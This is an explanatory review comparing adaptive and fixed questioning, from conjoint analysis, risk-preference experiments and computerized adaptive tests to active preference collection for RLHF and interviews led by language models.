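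A wrong model can harm an adaptive policy in two ways, because the policy uses the model both to interpret answers and to choose the next question. A wrong model can also be harder to notice than with a fixed questionnaire. Suppose respondents in the 16-level rent example answer wrongly 10% of the time, but the questioner assumes they never do. Adaptive halving then finds the right level for 66% of respondents. The questioner can't detect the errors for the other 34% from their answers, because every possible sequence of four answers fits one of the levels. With the fixed list of 15 questions, about three quarters of respondents would contradict themselves, for example by accepting level 9 and refusing level 6, and the questioner would discover the problem.

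The risk is greatest for methods that permanently rule out whatever conflicts with an answer. Chen and colleagues assume error-free answers, so a single mistake would rule out the investor's true utility curve, and every later question would be about the remaining curves. Wang and colleagues compared a method that rules out conflicting preferences with Bayesian methods that only make them less likely, without using adaptive questions. They reversed up to 30% of a simulated respondent's answers, starting with the pairs closest in value. On a dataset with 14 options, the first method's average support for the true preferences fell from 0.96 with no answers reversed to 0.80 with 30% reversed. One of the Bayesian versions started lower, at 0.92, but fell only to 0.85.

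Adaptive stopping can also fail when the model underestimates the errors in people's answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested a rule that stops asking questions once the model estimates a risk of 10% or less of choosing an option more than 5% worse than the best. When the model assumed small answer errors (σ around 0.3) but the true σ was 0.5, 17% to 18% of the choices made after the rule stopped were more than 5% worse than the best. With a more cautious assumed σ of 0.6, at most 9.5% were, and the rule still skipped 11% to 36% of the questions allowed after the starting comparisons.

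Lejeune Herman and colleagues compare adaptive and fixed designs when the model is wrong. They trained their network on the assumption that about 20% of factors matter, then tested it on experiments where the proportion was different, using 10 factors and 8 runs.

| Factors that matter | Adaptive F1 | Fixed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| 20% | 0.338 | 0.281 |
| 30% | 0.371 | 0.354 |
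| 40% | 0.391 | 0.339 |
| 50% | 0.420 | 0.448 |

Both scores rise with the proportion of factors that matter, since a named factor is then more likely to be correct. The adaptive network scores higher than the fixed design up to 40%, but not at 50%. In a second test, the proportion varied from one experiment to the next. The network was slightly ahead when the average was 20% or 40%, and behind by 0.425 to 0.462 when it was 60%. This is probably because the network had learned to concentrate on a few factors, while the fixed design spread its runs over all of them.

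So the adaptive design loses more from a large error in the prior, but not from a moderate one. But the differences are small, and the standard errors of the network's scores alone are 0.01 to 0.02. The test is also mild, because the results are still weighted sums with normally distributed errors. A factor that works best at a medium setting would break this assumption, and neither design could detect it because both use only high and low settings.

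## Experiments with people and adaptive tests in use

Adaptive questions usually do better than fixed ones in experiments with people, but the gain is modest when the fixed questionnaire is good. Among wine drinkers in three countries, adaptive questions raised the correlation between predicted and actual choices by 2% to 9%. Reported gains are larger in economics experiments, but the fixed questions there also differ from the adaptive ones in format.

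### Choosing wine

Conjoint analysis is a market-research method that uses a person's reactions to whole products to estimate how much each feature matters to them. The researcher describes a wine, for instance, by its origin, price and type of closure, and assumes its utility is the sum of part-worths, one for each feature. In choice-based conjoint analysis, each question asks the person to pick a favorite from a few products.

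*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, presents a way to adapt such questions to each respondent. The part-worths that fit all the answers so far form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each new answer cuts off a piece. The program looks for options that would be about equally attractive to someone at the center of the region, so that any answer removes a similar share. It also cuts across the region's longest axis, where the uncertainty is greatest. This extends the halving method from the rent example to many dimensions. The researchers tested it on 354 people who answered questions about executive education programs. They measured how fast the region shrank, but not how well the results predicted real choices.

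A single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the respondent's true part-worths. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) therefore allows for errors. If a respondent picks the best of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, that is equivalent to answering truthfully 60% of the time and picking at random otherwise, because 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. There is no way to tell which answers were random, so the program keeps one region for every subset of answers that might be truthful. A subset of s answers out of q has a weight of 0.6ˢ × 0.4^(q−s). After ten questions there are up to 1,024 regions.

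The experiment tested both versions on 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The wines had five features with four levels each, which makes 1,024 possible wines. Each person answered two sets of questions, with unrelated tasks in between. The first ten questions came from an adaptive method in one set and from a fixed questionnaire in the other. Everyone then ranked six cases of wine, with a 1 in 200 chance of winning one worth $100. For Australians the task was hypothetical because of legal rules on alcohol as a prize. The score was the correlation between this ranking and the one predicted from the person's earlier answers.

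The two fixed questionnaires were strong baselines. One used an orthogonal design, in which the levels of different features vary independently. The other used a customised design, which the researchers optimised for the average preferences of 66 people in a pretest.

| Panels | Fixed questionnaire | Correlation, fixed | Correlation, adaptive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Orthogonal | 0.430 | 0.468 (without errors) | 1.09 |
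| Australia and New Zealand | Customised | 0.449 | 0.483 (with errors) | 1.08 |
| United States | Customised | 0.293 | 0.300 (with errors) | 1.02 |

These differences are borderline significant, with p-values just below 0.07 for the orthogonal comparison and 0.06 for the customised one across all panels. In one of the two American panels, the fixed questionnaire did slightly better.

How the answers were analysed mattered more than how the questions were chosen. When Toubia and colleagues estimated each person's part-worths from the center of the region alone, the average correlation was 0.350. With hierarchical Bayes, which also uses other respondents' answers, it was 0.411. This gain of 0.061 is about 1.6 times the largest gain from adapting in the table (0.038), and it was also available for fixed questionnaires. For the American panels as a whole, adaptive and fixed questions gave only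 slightly different estimates of how much people valued each type of closure.

Some of the adaptive program's advantage may also have come from ratings collected before the choice questions. Everyone rated the levels of each feature, and the adaptive program used these ratings to identify each person's least-liked levels. The fixed questionnaires did not use them to select questions. A questionnaire that used the ratings once and then stayed fixed might have closed part of the gap.

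In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues use statistical learning theory instead of regions to handle errors. Their adaptive questionnaires did better than the benchmark methods in an online experiment with 500 participants.

### Attitudes to risk and delay

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a price list. Each row might offer a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row. The row where a person switches to the sure amount shows roughly how much the gamble is worth to them. A price list is therefore a fixed set of threshold questions, like the 15 rent questions, on one page.

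In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) compared price lists with adaptive choices between two options. Their program finds the most probable parameter values given the answers so far, then picks the question expected to narrow the probability distribution around those values the most. Participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, first stated how much they would pay for eight gambles, or how much money would make up for eight delays. The researchers then used the participants' answers to the price lists or adaptive choices to predict these amounts.

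For risk, 125 people answered 16 adaptive questions and 128 filled in three price lists with 35 rows in total. The adaptive questions predicted the stated amounts significantly better and took about as long. For delays, 150 people answered 20 adaptive questions and 146 filled in 15 price lists with 75 rows. The predictions were equally accurate, but the adaptive questions took significantly less time.

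A price list can give less information than its number of rows suggests, because someone who switches once in a list of 14 rows can do so in only 15 ways, counting never switching and switching at the start. The three risk lists allow 15 × 15 × 8 = 1,800 different responses, compared with 65,536 for 16 two-way choices. For delays, the lists allow more responses than the adaptive questions, 6¹⁵ (about 470 billion) compared with about a million. This may partly explain why adaptive questions predicted better for risk but not for delays.

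*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger comparison, with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Its method, dynamically optimised sequential experimentation (DOSE), assumes that a gain of x dollars has utility x^ρ and a loss of x dollars has utility −λx^ρ. People are loss averse if their λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1. The chance of choosing an option rises with its utility advantage, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and a third parameter, μ, measures how consistently the person chooses. After each answer, DOSE picks the question with the highest expected information gain about all three parameters.

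Each person answered ten adaptive questions about risk and ten about delays, and completed several price lists. Six months later, 1,465 of them did so again. The correlation between a measure's results on the two occasions shows how stable it is.

| Measure | Adaptive questions | Price lists |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of risk aversion over six months | 0.45 | 0.29 and 0.26 |
| Stability of patience over six months | 0.47 | 0.28 and 0.20 |
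| Correlation of risk aversion with cognitive ability | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Median time | 115 seconds for ten risk questions | 259 seconds for the instructions and first list |

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) attributes the stronger link with cognitive ability to smaller measurement errors. A result from the earlier paper supports this explanation: among people whose adaptive answers were more consistent than the median, the price lists also showed that those with higher cognitive ability were less averse to risk.

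Price lists can also fail to produce an estimate. Measuring loss aversion with them takes two lists, one with losses and one without. In another survey by Chapman and colleagues, 37% of participants gave answers to the two lists that no value of λ could explain. Such answers were more common among people with low cognitive ability, who tend to be more loss tolerant, so excluding these participants would make the population look more loss averse than it is.

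However, these results do not measure the adaptivity gap, because the adaptive questions are simpler than a price list and their estimates combine ten answers in a model, while each price-list measure uses a single switching point. A fair test of adaptivity would have given another group ten fixed choices in the same format and analysed them with the same model.

The same survey included a fixed question that asked people to divide money between a safe option and a risky project. It took 33 seconds and had a stability of 0.33. By the standard formula for combining k equally good measures with stability r, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), three such questions would have a stability of about 0.6 if their errors were independent. At that level they would be more stable than ten adaptive questions and take less time. The true figure would probably be lower, because people tend to repeat their own answers and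 the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. But the calculation shows that the price lists are a weak baseline.

Chapman and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of question choice. They reused data from 120 students who had each answered 140 questions, and let their program choose the order in which to look up each student's answers. Twenty adaptively chosen answers brought the estimates as close to those from all 140 as about 50 answers in random order did. The comparison uses real answers and questions in the same format, but the baseline is again a random order, not the best fixed list of 20.

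### How a computerized adaptive test works

Exams and health questionnaires use the same idea on a much larger scale. A computerized adaptive test has five parts.

1. **Item bank.** The test makers write many questions, often hundreds, and try them out on a large group of people beforehand.
2. **Response model.** From these trials, they estimate two numbers for each question. The difficulty, b, is the level of ability at which a person has an even chance of a right answer. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance rises around that level. A person of ability θ answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question in the place of the rival option.
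3. **Estimate.** The program starts from the average of the population and updates its estimate of θ after each answer.
4. **Choice of question.** The program calculates each remaining question's information, a²p(1 − p), at the current estimate and asks the question with the most. If all questions discriminate equally well, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
5. **Stopping rule.** The test ends when the standard error of the estimate is small enough or when the candidate reaches a maximum number of questions. A pass/fail test can stop earlier, once the program is confident which side of the pass mark the candidate is on. The NCLEX, the American licensing exam for nurses, has a rule of this kind.

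Suppose that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population, every question has a = 2, and the bank has a question at every difficulty. A candidate answers two questions correctly and then gets one wrong.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Most probable ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.52 | Right | 0.91 | 0.65 |
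| 3 | 0.91 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.53 |

If every question matched the candidate's true ability perfectly, ten questions would bring the standard error down to 0.30.

How much precision a fixed test loses depends on how far the candidate is from the average. The next table compares tests of ten questions. In the "average" test, all ten questions have a difficulty of 0. The "spread" test has two questions at each of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The figures are theoretical standard errors from the ten answers, without the prior.

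| Ability | Fixed, average | Fixed, spread | Two stages | Ideal adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The ideal adaptive test selects questions as if the candidate's ability were known from the start. A real one has to estimate that ability from its first few questions, so its errors are somewhat larger than the ideal test's. The designer of a fixed test has to choose between measuring people of average ability well and measuring everyone moderately well.

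### Tests in two stages

The two-stage column shows how much of this loss a single revision can recover. Everyone first answers five questions of average difficulty. Candidates with at most one right answer then get five questions of difficulty −1.5, those with two or three get five more of difficulty 0, and those with four or five get five of difficulty 1.5. This policy has two rounds of adaptivity. For average candidates, it is nearly as good as the ideal adaptive test. For candidates two standard deviations above average, its error is less than half that of the "average" test.

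The digital SAT, an American college admission test, uses multistage testing. Each section has two modules, and a student's answers in the first determine whether the second is easier or harder. Test writers can check each module's balance of topics in advance, which is difficult when a program chooses questions one at a time. Students can also go back and change answers within a module, whereas a test that adapts after every question usually has to lock each answer because the next question depends on it.

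Adapting helps much less with rating scales. Suppose a questionnaire about low mood asks how often the respondent has various feelings, with five possible answers from "never" to "always". Each question again has a discrimination of 2, and the four boundaries between neighboring answers lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the scale. Under the graded response model, which applies the formula above to each boundary, ten such questions given to everyone have a standard error of 0.29 both at the average and one standard deviation above it, and 0.35 two standard deviations above it.

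An adaptive program with versions of these questions at every level of severity could do no better than 0.29 for anyone, so a respondent near the average gains nothing from it. For someone two standard deviations above the average, the fixed list would need about 1.5 times as many questions to match the adaptive program. A short fixed form already works over a wide range because each rating covers several thresholds at once, as one digit question covers several intervals.

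### Order, fatigue and waiting

The theorems assume that the chance of an answer depends only on the question and the respondent's hidden state, but in practice it also depends on the questions before it. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann found significant order effects in a choice experiment in South Africa and concluded that these effects would distort the results if researchers did not correct for them. In the American survey, Chapman and colleagues noticed that people switched more often than expected at conspicuous rows of a price list, such as the first, the last or the one at the midpoint of the gamble.

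A researcher with a fixed questionnaire can ask the questions in random order and measure the effect of the order, but in an adaptive questionnaire the order depends on the answers. If people who accept a high rent in the first question are then asked about even higher rents, and hearing high figures makes them more willing to pay, the results will exaggerate the differences between people. Randomly varying the first question would reveal some of this effect but would make the start less informative.

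Fatigue favors adaptive questionnaires to the extent that they are shorter. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* reports an experiment that randomized the order of questions in household surveys lasting two to three hours. An additional hour of surveying raised the probability that a respondent skipped a question by 10% to 64% and lowered reported food spending by 25%. The effects were similar in phone surveys in which people already knew the questions. But saving a few minutes changes little if fatigue builds up over hours. The ten risk questions took 144 seconds (4% of an hour) less than the first price list and its instructions.

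Adaptive questions can also be more tiring to answer, because a program that looks for near-ties gives people only difficult choices. The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiment by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, 16 adaptive questions about gambles took as long as three price lists. In the American survey, people of high and low cognitive ability took about the same time on the adaptive questions, but on the price lists the quarter with the lowest scores took 34 seconds longer than the top quarter.

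Both teams of economists calculated the whole decision tree beforehand and stored it as a table, so that respondents would not have to wait while a program worked out the next question. During the interview, the computer only looks up the next row. The table has 65,535 rows for 16 two-way choices and 1,048,575 for 20.

The size of the tree limits how adaptive such a questionnaire can be. Chapman and colleagues found a single tree for all 20 questions impractical on their survey company's system, so they built separate trees for the ten risk questions and the ten delay questions. The risk answers affected the delay questions only by determining which of ten starting priors was used. To keep the calculations manageable, they selected the risk questions using a coarse prior with 960 combinations of parameter values and analysed the answers using a finer one.

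### Comparable scores and strategic answers

Raw scores on a fixed questionnaire can be compared directly. In an adaptive test, candidates of very different abilities all get about half the questions right, because the program chooses questions that each candidate has an even chance of answering correctly. Their results can therefore be compared only through the response model. If a question is harder for one group of people than the model predicts, the error affects only the estimates of people who were asked that question.

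Raw percentages from adaptive data can mislead. Chapman and colleagues plot how often people accepted gambles against how favorable the gambles were. For gambles that involve losses, people with the lowest cognitive ability scores accepted very bad gambles more often than mildly bad ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The pattern arose because the program had offered the very bad gambles only to people whose earlier answers had shown that they liked such bets.

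Adaptive questioning also gives respondents a reason to lie if their answers affect what they are offered later. Suppose an experimenter offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that pays $10 or nothing with equal chances. The first sure amount is $5, and the program sets each later amount at the midpoint of the range that remains. After four choices, one is drawn at random and carried out. A person who values the gamble at $4 earns the equivalent of $4.34 on average by answering truthfully. If the person instead pretends to prefer the gamble to $5 and then to $7.50, the next offers are $8.75 and $8.13, and accepting both raises the average to $6.22. The experimenter would then conclude that the gamble is worth about $8 to this person.

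The gain seems smaller in real experiments. In an appendix, Chapman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ray and others that used ten adaptive questions. A participant who could foresee every later question would have earned only 8% more than one who picked the better option each time. Telling participants that they could manipulate the sequence did not raise their average earnings, and most said they had not tried to.

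Experimenters can also remove the incentive to manipulate by drawing the question that counts from the list of all possible questions, and asking it at the end if the respondent has not yet answered it. The questions a respondent receives then have no effect on the payment. But each answer is less likely to count, so respondents have less reason to take care. For their own survey, Chapman and colleagues limited the top prize in every second question to $7 to make manipulation harder.

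An adaptive exam that always picks the most informative question gives nearly everyone the same opening questions. These soon become known, and candidates can gain by learning them beforehand. Test makers therefore choose at random among several good questions, which makes each test slightly less efficient.

### Whether adaptive questions bias the estimates

In 2005, Hauser and Toubia raised a more basic objection. If the program chooses questions based on earlier answers, any errors in those answers affect which questions it asks. Ordinary estimates assume that the errors and the choice of questions are unrelated, so they can be systematically wrong.

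Suppose a researcher can ask each person two questions, and the first is whether they would take flat A at a certain rent. Half of the people are keen and say yes three quarters of the time, and the other half are reluctant and say yes one quarter of the time, so the average is 50%. If a person says yes, the second question is about another flat. If they say no, the researcher asks about flat A again to make sure.

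| Answers about flat A | Share of people | Share of yes answers | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| No, then yes | 18.75% | 50% | 50% |
| No, then no | 31.25% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | | 59.4% | 50% |

Averaging each person's share of yes answers gives 59.4%, which is too high because only the people who said no get another chance to say yes. Each answer is an unbiased draw, and the bias comes entirely from how the second question is chosen.

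Bayes' rule gives the right average without any correction for the adaptive questions. The reason is that the probability of a whole interview, for someone with hidden state θ, splits into two kinds of factors:

P(interview | θ) = ∏ P(answer i | question i, θ) × ∏ P(question i | earlier questions and answers).

The program chooses each question based on the earlier questions and answers, without knowing θ, so the second product is the same for every θ and cancels in Bayes' rule. The conclusions are therefore the same as if the researcher had fixed the same questions in advance and received the same answers. This holds for any method based on the likelihood, the probability of the answers as a function of θ.

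The argument holds only if the analysis includes everything that influenced the choice of questions. In the wine experiment, the program chose questions based partly on the preliminary ratings, so Toubia and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate the part-worths. If they had left the ratings out, the choice of questions would have depended on information about θ missing from the analysis, and the second product would not have canceled.

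The argument also requires the right model of how people answer. Suppose that people who are asked about flat A twice simply repeat their first answer, but the researcher treats the two answers as independent. Half of the respondents then say yes once and get an estimate of 62.5%, and the other half say no twice and get 30%. The average is 46.25%, which is too low. If the researcher had asked everyone about flat A twice, the estimates would have been 70% and 30%. These are too extreme for individuals, but they average exactly 50% because the errors in the two directions cancel. With the wrong model, adaptive questioning therefore makes the population average wrong as well as the individual estimates.

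Researchers can check how much their conclusions depend on the model by analysing the same answers with several models. Chapman and colleagues did this for loss aversion. They selected their questions with one utility formula, then analysed the answers with two others, one of which allowed utility to curve differently for gains and losses. The estimated share of loss-tolerant Americans ranged from 46% to 53%, and the median λ from 0.98 to 1.12. Earlier experiments with the same adaptive method, mostly on students, had found a median λ of 1.99, with 10% of participants loss tolerant. The estimates therefore differed much more between populations than between models.

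## Fixed and adaptive preference data for AI systems

Developers who train a language model on human preferences learn more from each comparison if they keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes. But the largest reported gains do not measure the adaptivity gap, because the model changes along with the questions. The case for adapting is weaker when the goal is to learn one person's values. In two 2026 studies with real people, interviews with adaptive follow-up questions predicted people's judgments no better than interviews with fixed questions.

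### Offline and online training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn people's preferences into the behavior of a language model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a model on human-written answers. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. The scores are the utilities of the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

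A question in this setting is a pair of responses, and the hidden state is what people prefer. In offline training, developers collect all the comparisons before they adjust the model, and the responses come from the starting model. Li and Yan write that most existing implementations work this way. In online training, developers collect a batch of comparisons, update both models, and let the updated language model write the responses for the next batch.

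Online training does not by itself produce informative questions. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive exploration, which compares whatever responses the current model generates, from active exploration, which seeks responses whose quality is still uncertain.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots by learning from choices between pairs of short clips. In an early test of offline collection, they asked all the questions at the start of training. The results were poor because the reward model had seen only early behavior and captured only part of the goal. In Pong, a program trained this way sometimes avoided losing points but did not score any.

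Choosing comparisons by uncertainty also gave disappointing early results with language models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This worked no better than choosing pairs at random, and the disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors.

Later results were more favorable. The literature review in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and others in which choosing comparisons by uncertainty significantly improved the reward model, even though the language model stayed fixed. According to the review, earlier active exploration methods made each comparison two to five times as useful.

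### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger saving in March 2026. They started with a nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The labels came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew a choice at random with that probability.

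The study compares four procedures, all using the same simulator.

| Procedure | Model that writes the responses | Choice of the pair | Rounds per 200,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | 1 |
| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 choices | Random | 8 |
| Online | Updated after every 64 choices | Random two of 16 responses | 3,125 |
| Information-directed | Updated after every 64 choices | Most informative two of 16 responses | 3,125 |

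The information-directed procedure repeats the following steps:

1. Take the next 64 prompts and let the current language model write 16 responses to each.
2. For each prompt, consider all 120 possible pairs of responses. Let 100 versions of the reward model predict the probability that the simulator prefers one response to the other, and pick the pair for which these predictions vary most.
3. Ask the simulator to choose between the two responses in each selected pair.
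4. Use the 64 choices to update the reward model and its 100 versions.
5. Adjust the language model slightly and continue with the next prompts.

The 100 versions share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its end, which add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each version combines a trainable network with a random one that never changes. The random networks make the versions' predictions differ until training on the choices brings them into agreement.

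The selection rule distinguishes a lack of knowledge about the simulator's preferences from a close contest between two responses. If all 100 versions predict a 50% chance for each response, the variance of their predictions is zero, and the procedure does not ask the simulator to compare the responses because the versions already agree. If half of the versions predict a 10% chance for one response and the other half predict 90%, the average is also 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the simulator's choice gives evidence about which half is closer to the truth.

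In one of the study's examples, a prompt asks whether a comment about water intake expresses positive or negative sentiment. The pair of responses with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them reveals almost nothing. The pair with the largest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

The language model learns from the reward model's predictions. If a response has a 70% chance of beating its rival, its training signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the rival's is −0.2. A positive signal makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. Asghari and colleagues found that online training of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an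 earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but with worse results.

The measure of performance was the win rate, the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's over 1,000 prompts not used in training. The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. The simulator supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so this result shows how quickly the procedure learns the simulator's preferences. People may be less consistent than the simulator, or inconsistent in ways that the Bradley–Terry model does not describe.

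The study also extrapolates to a 1,000-fold difference in the number of choices needed. Asghari and colleagues fitted w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b) to the win rates of both procedures, where n is the number of choices and each procedure has its own a and b. Extending the curves suggests that 1 million choices in the information-directed procedure would match 1 billion choices offline, but the training set had only 200,000 prompts, with one choice each.

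The projection depends heavily on the fitted exponents. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at 1 million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at 1 million choices would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, although offline training might level off below that.

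### Why the saving is not an adaptivity gap

An adaptivity gap compares two questioners who can ask the same questions, but in the DeepMind study the available questions change as the language model improves during training. Suppose the starting model solves a certain kind of arithmetic problem once in 1,000 attempts. A random pair of its responses then includes exactly one correct answer about 0.2% of the time, so an offline list almost never includes a comparison between a correct answer and a wrong one. If training raises the success rate to 20%, a random pair includes exactly one correct answer 32% of the time.

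The online questioner benefits here both from knowing the earlier choices and from having a model that writes better responses. A developer who could get correct answers from another source, such as a stronger model or a human expert, could put them in a fixed list. Some of the saving would then disappear, even though the simulator's preferences had not changed.

The offline baseline also consists of random pairs from the starting model, so the tenfold figure has the same weakness as the simulations that compare adaptive questions only with random ones. A stricter baseline would be a fixed list made by generating 16 responses to each prompt with the starting model and choosing the best pair.

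Online and information-directed training both use 16 responses from the current model and differ mainly in how they pick two of them. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty-guided selection each bring a large gain. The information-directed procedure also has a more elaborate reward model, but giving the other procedures a similar one did not help them. Comparing online with information-directed training isolates the value of picking informative pairs among adaptive procedures, but does not show what an optimised fixed list would achieve.

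Periodic training falls between offline and online training, because it revises the questions only about eight times in 200,000 choices. It did much better than offline training, and more frequent revisions improve it further. However, each revision retrains the models from scratch, so frequent revisions need much more computing power. In another test, the researchers updated the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the full online procedure. Part of the tenfold saving therefore comes from how the program learns from the answers rather than from which questions it asks.

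### When the choice of comparisons goes wrong

Theoretical comparisons of active and passive training have a similar baseline problem. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that a learner who picks the comparisons loses reward of at most order d·√(K/T), apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of comparisons and K is 1 divided by the information in the most one-sided comparison. If rewards differ by at most 3, K is about 22. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound.

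For a passive learner, who receives a dataset collected by somebody else, the bound depends on how well the data cover the responses that the best model would give. If the coverage is poor, collecting more data of the same kind may hardly help. A passive learner is therefore worse off than a questioner who designs a fixed list. Scheid and colleagues' fixed list also loses at most on the order of 1/√T for a given number of features, so the advantage of active over passive learning in these bounds comes from choosing the comparisons, even if they are fixed in advance.

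Adaptive collection can also do much worse than a simple fixed list. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. Li and Yan analyse a published online method that favors answers whose advantage over a reference answer is still uncertain. If A is the reference, B and C remain uncertain until the method compares them with A, so it keeps favoring them. Because it draws both answers in each comparison from the same model, it mostly compares B with C, which gives no information about A.

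Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this method stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable score for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r/β. The largest reward the method allows is r, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r/β is 20, that number exceeds 240 million. By contrast, a fixed list that compares each of the three pairs 100 times would almost certainly identify A as the best answer. Their own method avoids the problem by comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous version.

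A method can also waste questions by always comparing new responses with those of the weak starting model. As the trained model improves, it wins nearly every time, so the choices carry little information. Chen and colleagues instead compare against one model for a while and then replace it with the latest version, which keeps the two closely matched. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas earlier guarantees grew exponentially.

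### Interviews led by a language model

RLHF usually combines many people's choices into one reward model. A language model can also interview a single person and use the answers to predict what that person would want. Because the model writes its own questions, comparing it with a fixed questionnaire can confuse the benefit of adapting the questions with the benefits of good wording and free-text answers.

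*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 388 people. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open-ended questions, asked yes/no questions, or described cases for the person to judge. Afterwards, GPT-4 predicted each person's answers to new cases. The score measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers and how quickly this rose during the interview.

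Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, which amounts to a fixed questionnaire with one question. GPT-4's interviews did better than the written paragraphs on the time-based score in 7 of 10 comparisons. The yes/no questions did better in every subject, but the advantage was not statistically significant for moral judgments.

For articles, one more group of participants rated random examples, and another rated examples drawn in rotation from 15 clusters of similar articles. Li and colleagues call the rotation active learning, but the order of the clusters doesn't depend on the ratings, so it is closer to a fixed questionnaire designed for variety. Open-ended questions from GPT-4 did significantly better than both. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because an answer about someone's hobbies can reveal much more than a rating of one article. No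 group answered a fixed list of good questions in the same format as the interviews.

The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. It imitated people well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on moral judgments. Results with simulated users may therefore be least reliable for questions about values.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a language model to list hypotheses about the user, removes those that conflict with earlier answers, and generates several candidate questions. It then estimates each question's expected information gain and asks the one with the highest estimate. A language model plays the user in all the main tests.

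The estimate subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the questioner knew the truth. The researchers illustrate this with a game of guessing a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits remain for someone who knows who the celebrity is, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a similar uncertainty of 0.89 bits, but for most celebrities the questioner would still have to guess even after learning the name, so the expected gain is only 0.01 bits.

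In games of Twenty Questions, the method identified the target 37 percentage points more often on average than a model that was only told to ask informative questions. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the success rate for animals rose from 45% to 93%. Without the step that removes hypotheses conflicting with earlier answers, the success rate fell to 25%, so an interviewer can react to every answer and still use the answers poorly. The method also improved film recommendations for simulated users after five multiple-choice questions. All the rival methods were adaptive, so these results compare adaptive methods with each other and not with a fixed questionnaire.

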